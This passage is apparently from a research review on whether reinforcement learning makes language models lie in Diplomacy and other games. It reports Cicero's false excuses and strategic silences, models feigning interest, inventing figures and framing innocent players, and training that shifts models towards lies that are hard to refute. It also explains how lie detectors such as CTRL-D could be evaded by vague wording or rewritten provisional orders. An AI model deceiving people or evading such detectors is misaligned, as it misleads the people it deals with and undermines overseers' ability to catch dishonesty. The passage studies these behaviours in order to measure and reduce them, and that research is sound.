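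Park and colleagues quote a member of the Meta team as saying that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. These cases refute that claim. The planner chooses every attack for its expected value, so an attack on an ally is as intentional as anything else Cicero does.

#### The phone call

After Cicero's infrastructure failed for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This false claim had nothing to do with orders, so basing messages on planned orders could not have prevented it. People often write such things in online games, and the model imitated them. The experiment depended on Cicero passing as human, and the excuse helped it do so, regardless of why the model produced it.

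#### What the examples can support

Park and colleagues show that Cicero misled people and that its builders' paper had left out such cases. They don't show how often this happened, so their evidence doesn't support calling the deception "systematic". The best available rates come from the 24 later games, in which Cicero broke fewer checkable commitments per message than people did, so calling it an "expert liar" also goes beyond the evidence.

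*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) follows Park and colleagues' definition of deception. It classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what Cicero leads other players to believe, though it acknowledges that the builders aimed for honesty. It also cites the filter that discards messages likely to harm Cicero's position, often ones that reveal a planned attack. This filter, which the builders added deliberately, is the clearest case of a withheld plan.

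### Silence and a convenient excuse

In an account that Dharna and colleagues published in 2026, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player and a co-author of the Cicero paper, recalls that Cicero generally didn't lie about its plans. When Cicero was about to betray a player, its language model would produce honest messages, the filter would reject them all as bad for Cicero, and the player would hear nothing. Cicero also sometimes stopped replying when an ally turned down its plan and proposed one that was worse for Cicero.

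Less innocently, if Cicero still wanted to work with the player, it would often open the next turn by apologising for not having seen the message in time and saying it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes Cicero learned this from people, who often write such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player.

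By staying silent, Cicero withheld its plan, but its excuse misstated two facts. Cicero had received the message, and it had kept its orders because they were better for it. Neither the plan nor the filter prevented the false excuse, because the plan covers future orders and the excuse was about the past. The program that counted broken commitments would miss both the silence and the excuse, since Cicero promised nothing by staying silent and the excuse contained no order to check. The 0.8% in the table therefore doesn't fully measure Cicero's honesty towards people.

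Zijlstra gives no numbers, and he is recalling games from several years earlier. But he helped build Cicero and has no obvious reason to invent a flaw in it. A program could count how often this happened by searching the logs for the apology and checking whether a message had arrived before Cicero's last set of orders.

He also recalls a betrayal in a no-press game, in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Austria's home centres. Players would often take this as an act of war. Diplodocus then repeatedly supported Zijlstra's Austrian units where they needed no support, which he read as an offer to cooperate. When he lowered his guard, it launched a crippling attack. Players can thus be deceived without messages, although orders alone leave no statement to check.

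### Detecting offers that are too good to be true

The program that counts broken commitments works only after the turn is over. *Should I Trust You?* describes a detector, CTRL-D, that examines a proposal when it arrives. The parser extracts the proposed orders, Cicero's value network estimates the outcomes if the sender keeps the promise and if the sender breaks it, and CTRL-D compares them.

Suppose Italy offers to support a French attack from Burgundy on Munich. France had planned to keep the army in Burgundy, where it helps protect Marseilles. If France attacks instead, Italy could take Marseilles.

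| | Italy keeps its promise | Italy attacks Marseilles |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks Munich | France 24% | France 15%, Italy 22% |
| France stays in Burgundy | France 20% | Italy 19% |

CTRL-D calculates three differences from such values:

bait = 24 − 20 = 4 points, what France would gain by accepting an honest offer

switch = 24 − 15 = 9 points, what France would lose if it accepted and Italy broke its word

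edge = 22 − 19 = 3 points, what Italy's attack would gain from France's acceptance

A small neural network takes the three numbers and a numerical representation of the message text, and estimates whether the message is a lie. The team trained it on 1,844 messages, most with orders the parser had extracted.

The differences would be the same if Italy fully intended to keep its promise. They measure the opportunity for a betrayal without comparing what Italy would get by betraying France with what it would get by helping. If helping were worth 25% to Italy, Italy would have no reason to attack Marseilles, but bait, switch and edge would not change. The value network can already calculate this comparison, so adding it would be simple.

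In a set of 1,000 human messages, senders had marked 80 as lies. CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were among those 80. This precision of 95% is high, but with only 20 flags the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75%. CTRL-D missed 61 lies, and for 41 of these the parser had found no proposed orders. Correcting the parser's output by hand raised the share of lies CTRL-D caught from 24% to 30%.

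For comparison, the team asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge the same messages, giving it the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender. It flagged 45.5% of the messages as deceptive, and about 9.5% of those flags were correct, compared with 8% for random flagging. A language model given Cicero's predicted orders tends to treat any other plan as deception, although a Diplomacy position usually offers several reasonable plans.

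CTRL-D had a precision of 73% on Meta's much larger collection of games, which includes some with Cicero. For these games, the reviewers had no labels from the senders and only compared promises with final orders, so they could not tell lies from sincere promises that were later broken.

#### Testing other models with it

CTRL-D needs only the board and the messages, so researchers could run it on games by any trained model, such as Good Start Labs' Qwen3-235B before and after reinforcement learning. A rise in flagged proposals after training would be a warning sign. CTRL-D would work best alongside the model's provisional orders for each message, which would show whether the model had already planned the betrayal that CTRL-D identified as profitable.

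Suppose CTRL-D had the same error rates on a model's messages as on human messages. If the model lied in 5% of 10,000 messages, CTRL-D would catch about 119 lies and raise about ten false alarms. If the model lied in only 0.1% of them, it would catch about two lies and raise about eleven false alarms. Most flags on a mostly honest model would therefore be wrong, and a person would have to read each flagged message.

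Training could also change the detector's accuracy, because the network learned from how people phrase their lies. The paper warns that knowledge of such detectors may help future systems mask deception. Subtracting reward for every flag would encourage such masking, since the easiest way to avoid a flag is to make proposals too vague for the parser.

### Models without a separate planner

Cicero's results don't carry over directly to a single language model trained by reinforcement learning, mainly because Cicero's language model learned its messages from people and not from game reward. A false promise that won a centre therefore never made it more likely to write another. In Good Start Labs' run, the same weights produce the messages and the orders, and GRPO reinforces both whenever the game goes well.

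A single model also has no fixed plan that its messages must match. It may write to England before settling on its orders, so the low rate of lies in Cicero's games gives no reason to expect a low rate here. It has no filter to block messages that reveal an attack. A model about to attack an ally must itself learn when to reveal the attack, stay silent or mislead, and a reward for centres favours whichever works best. If each message also adds to the reward, as it did in that run, the model misses out on that reward by staying silent.

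Some of Cicero's faults may be rarer in a single model. Cicero's language model had no record of the planner's reasons, but a single model answering a question about last year can read its own earlier messages and orders, and often its diary. It therefore has the information to explain an attack truthfully, though training may not lead it to use that information honestly.

Builders could restore part of Cicero's design by having the model choose its orders before it writes and using a second, frozen model to reject messages that contradict them. Cicero's record suggests extending that check to later turns, past events and statements about other players, where Cicero's checks missed false statements. The check should also run again when the orders change, so that the model can warn an ally it has made a promise to. Such a warning would sometimes lose the model a centre, so training that rewards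 only centres would do little to encourage it.

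## Experiments in other games on reward and lying

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of a language model's lies in Diplomacy before and after reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues came closest when they tested for secret attacks and found no significant change. Several of their other hypotheses concern ways of arguing that an honest player could use as easily as a liar, such as uniting two players against a shared enemy or offering a concession for a commitment. The best controlled evidence therefore comes from other games in which researchers trained models to win and examined how truthful the models were.

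### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) is an early experiment of this kind that predates today's general language models. Two players chatted to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Both saw the same items, but each had private values for them, and the full set was worth 10 points to each player. If they failed to agree, both scored zero. The team collected 5,808 such conversations between people and trained small recurrent networks from scratch to imitate them.

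The imitators wrote fluently but gave in too easily. The team then trained one of them further by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy. After each conversation, every word the agent had written received the credit

γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, T − t is the word's distance from the end, and γ is 0.95. If the agent scores 8 when its average is 6, the last word gets a credit of 2 and a word five places earlier gets about 1.5. As in GRPO, the credit depends on the result, not on whether the words were true. Some versions of the agent also planned during play by drafting ten replies, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the reply with the highest expected score.

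Lewis and colleagues found many cases where an agent feigned interest in a worthless item so that it could later "compromise" by giving it up. In their example, only the two hats have any value to the agent. It asks for everything except the ball, and when the person refuses, it offers to take just the hats. The person accepts, and the agent scores 10 out of 10.

This is weaker evidence of learned lying than it sounds. The team found the cases by reading conversations and did not count them, so their rate can't be compared with the imitator's. The agent in the example also planned its replies, so reward training may not be the cause. Its opening offer misled the other player but stated nothing false, since the agent would have accepted the deal it proposed. The agent also often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which is closer to lying, although Lewis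 and colleagues class it as a language error.

When the team updated both agents by reinforcement learning, their messages also drifted away from human English. The team therefore kept one agent frozen and retrained the other on human conversations after every four reinforcement updates. This drift resembles the private conventions that DORA developed in its orders.

The tactics worked much better on the frozen imitator than on people. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score against the imitator from 5.4 to 7.1. Against people, the trained agent averaged 4.3, compared with 4.7 for the imitator, and the share of conversations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. People often preferred zero points to giving in to a partner who kept rephrasing the same demand, and training against the imitator had not prepared the agent for this.

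### Winning customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two general models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured misleading statements before and after training. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

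For each source, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. One training method fine-tuned the model on the winning messages. The other also trained it to predict what the simulated people had thought of both messages. Neither method is GRPO. The first resembles how Li and colleagues selected Diplomacy messages from phases in which a player gained centres.

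The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, out of 1,024 sources kept apart from training.

| Problem | Model | Before | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Invented figures in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
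| Invented figures in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The largest change El and Zou report is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, which is too large to be due to chance. Qwen's 57% increase in misrepresentation, from about nine pitches to about 15, is only one standard error. That version of Qwen also won just 50.1% of its contests against the untrained model, so it did not gain sales by misleading customers.

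After Llama was trained on winning posts and comments, its posts won 52.4% of contests against the untrained model's posts, and the share with invented figures fell by 2.3 points. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, by 18% on average, but invented figures in campaign statements did not become more or less common on average.

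The abstract makes the trade-off look tighter than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two versions of Llama trained by different methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

The test for disinformation checks only whether a message contains figures missing from the source. One post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article had "at least 78", which could be a lie or a careless error. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Adding a copy fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from selecting winners and how much from fine-tuning of any kind.

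### Hidden-role games

The experiment closest to Diplomacy is in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3 models on three games in which a few players conceal their identity. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves kill a villager each night, and by day everyone talks and votes to execute a suspect.

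The team first fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on turns from games that stronger models had won, then applied GRPO with a reward for winning or losing and a penalty for actions the program couldn't read. The model held one seat beside frozen teammates and played against Gemma-3-27B. Its win rate on the three training games rose from 33% to 57% after fine-tuning and to 81% after 180 GRPO updates. On three games it had not trained on, its win rate rose from 39% to 40% and then to 54%.

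The team measured deception by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 label the model's speeches. Claude had access to every player's role and private information but not to how far training had gone. The team also tested the models outside the games on AI-LieDar, a set of 290 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide something, such as a fault in a product.

| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
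|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden player accuses someone it knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Hidden player states another known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| AI-LieDar: false answers | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |
| AI-LieDar: partial lies | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| AI-LieDar: truthful answers | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |

He and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning changed how the model deceives rather than how much. False claims that the game record could refute became rarer, and accusations that it could not refute became more common. However, a player who accuses someone it knows to be innocent is also lying. These accusations rose by 18 points after the imitation stage, while other falsehoods fell by six points, although the second figure leaves out one of the six games. The hidden players therefore probably lied more overall.

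Outside the games, the trained model gave fewer false answers than it had after imitation learning, but no more truthful ones, because it concealed information or equivocated instead. If Diplomacy training had the same effect, comparing the model's promises with its orders would make it look more honest, because it would have switched to deceiving players through rumours, vague assurances and claims about other players' intentions.

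The model became more honest where honesty helped its team. The Seer, a villager who checks one player each night to learn whether they are a werewolf, announced the result in 63% of speeches after 180 updates, up from 35% after imitation. The same model played both sides, so it learned to share what it knew as the Seer and to frame innocent players when it was a werewolf.

The deception the model learned helped only against the opponent it had trained against. When the model played the hidden side, its win rate against Gemma rose from 51.9% after imitation to 74.4%, but its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not trained against, stayed at 37.5%. When it played the other side, its gains came largely from sharing information and coordinating votes, and its win rate against Qwen rose from 40.8% to 57.2%. Any tricks that Good Start Labs' Diplomacy model learned could likewise fail against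 new opponents.

The lie labels come from one training run, so a second run could give different rates. Ten lighter runs did reproduce the changes in voting and another fault, copied speech. In the main run, the share of speeches that nearly copied an earlier one rose from 19% after imitation to 52% after 120 updates, although no reward depended on the number of messages. The reward per message may therefore not be the only reason the Diplomacy model repeated itself.

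### Haggling over a price

Two bargaining studies report similar results on hard tactics, but only *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) evaluates honesty. It has language models haggle when each side knows things the other doesn't. Models that bargained harder for their own gain also deceived more, and reinforcement learning strengthened both tendencies. Training two agents together by self-play reduced their combined gains.

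In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), supervised examples taught a buyer to open below its target price, cite outside reasons and reveal less of its private target. Reinforcement learning then selected the tactics that earned more reward. Hiding a target price only withholds information, but the trained agents also used phrases such as "final offer" while staying polite. Such a phrase is a lie if the buyer would pay more, so counting these phrases does not show how often the agents lied.

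### What prompted models do without training

Studies of prompted models show how honest models are before Diplomacy training, but not how reward changes their honesty. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, general models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack, and kept more of their promises of neutrality or defence. Some of the broken promises may have been sincere when the model made them, or failed because of a badly written order. Still, if a model breaks most of its promises of support, reinforcement learning has many chances to reward a broken promise that coincides with a gain.

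However, models not trained to deceive often do it clumsily. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had copies of Llama 3.2 play 1,100 text games of Among Us, another hidden-role game. The impostors mostly equivocated and rarely lied outright, and those that deceived more did not reliably win more often. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), explicit permission to deceive raised the density of deception in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 without improving its win rate. Reward for winning would not reinforce deception of this kind unless the model got better at it.

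### Why Diplomacy training might produce liars

The trained models share some features with a Diplomacy player, but the consequences of a lie differ.

| Game | What earns reward | When a false statement can come to light | What the listener can do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, hats and balls | Value of the items won | Never, because values stay private | Refuse the deal |
| Sales, campaigns and posts | Audience's choice | Never in the simulation | Nothing |
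| Hidden-role games | Team's win | Sometimes, through votes and revealed roles | Vote the speaker out |
| Diplomacy | Supply centres or final score | Often the same turn, for promised orders | Withdraw support, attack or warn others |

In all of them the reward ignores whether a message is true, and in the experiments that was enough to make some forms of deception more common. Messages are also what economists call cheap talk, meaning that sending them has no direct effect on payoffs and commits nobody to anything. Good Start Labs changed this by adding a reward for each message.

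Betrayal can also gain a player more centres than cooperation, especially late in a game. Suppose an alliance with Germany gains France half a centre a year, while a false promise followed by an attack gains two centres at once and ends the alliance. The attack is better when fewer than four years remain, so in training games that last three years, France would do best to betray Germany as soon as it could. If Germany's revenge takes another half centre a year from France, the attack is better only in the last two years. A model trained on short games therefore learns to lie more readily than one trained on full games.

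In Diplomacy, each player also takes both roles of a hidden-role game. France needs Italy to believe its true promises while they attack Munich together, and its false ones when France attacks Italy. The results of He and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to tell these situations apart. It would then be honest for most of the game and deceptive when it matters, so an average lie rate would understate the problem.

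### Why it might not

The main reason to expect otherwise is that Diplomacy players can punish liars for many game years. Dharna and colleagues note that Cicero risked losing its opponents' trust if it overused even silences and excuses. But a model learns to avoid lying for this reason only if its training opponents punish lies, and frozen opponents can retaliate only within the same game. Promises are also private, so when France lies to Germany, England learns of it only if Germany tells England and England believes it. Lewis and colleagues' agent is an example of a model trained with a partner that was too forgiving.

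Opponents could instead learn to discount what they hear, and lying would then gain a player nothing. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) summarises research on cheap talk, which finds that messages can carry information when players' interests are sufficiently aligned, and that reputation and repeated play can make messages credible. When interests conflict, listeners may do best to ignore the messages.

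Current models don't start out that sceptical. Lorè and colleagues had pairs of small prompted models play ten rounds of simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the models could send one non-binding sentence before each choice, the share of rounds in which both cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points. Models that respond so readily to such messages are easy to exploit. Teaching them to discount lies means training their opponents too, and this self-play can fail. It collapsed near update 90 in He and colleagues' experiment, and in Diplomacy it can also settle into a truce.

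Designers can also include honesty in the reward. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning over whole conversations to reduce deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) trains models in both directions, with one reward for the outcome a company prefers and another for the outcome it owes. It also tests whether the model knows what the company owes, so that ignorance is not mistaken for deception. In its experiments, the untrained model earns one reward more often than the other, which is a practical difficulty because an honesty reward has little to reinforce if the model is almost never honest when it has an incentive to deceive.

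The size of the penalty matters as well. In Good Start Labs' reward, an early capture of Munich was worth at least 1.6 points to France. At 1.6 points, a lie that raises the chance of success from 30% to 55% gains France 0.4 points on average. If the lie detector CTRL-D caught 24% of the model's lies, as it did with human lies, a penalty of two points per flagged lie would take away 0.48 points on average, slightly more than the lie gains. If vaguer wording cut the detection rate to 5%, the average penalty would fall to 0.1 points, and lying would again increase France's average reward.

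He and colleagues' model shifted similarly towards statements that are hard to refute, without any penalty for lying. A check that compares each message with provisional orders written beforehand would be harder to evade through wording, at least for promises about orders. But the model could write provisional orders that match its promise, then change them after the other player replies.
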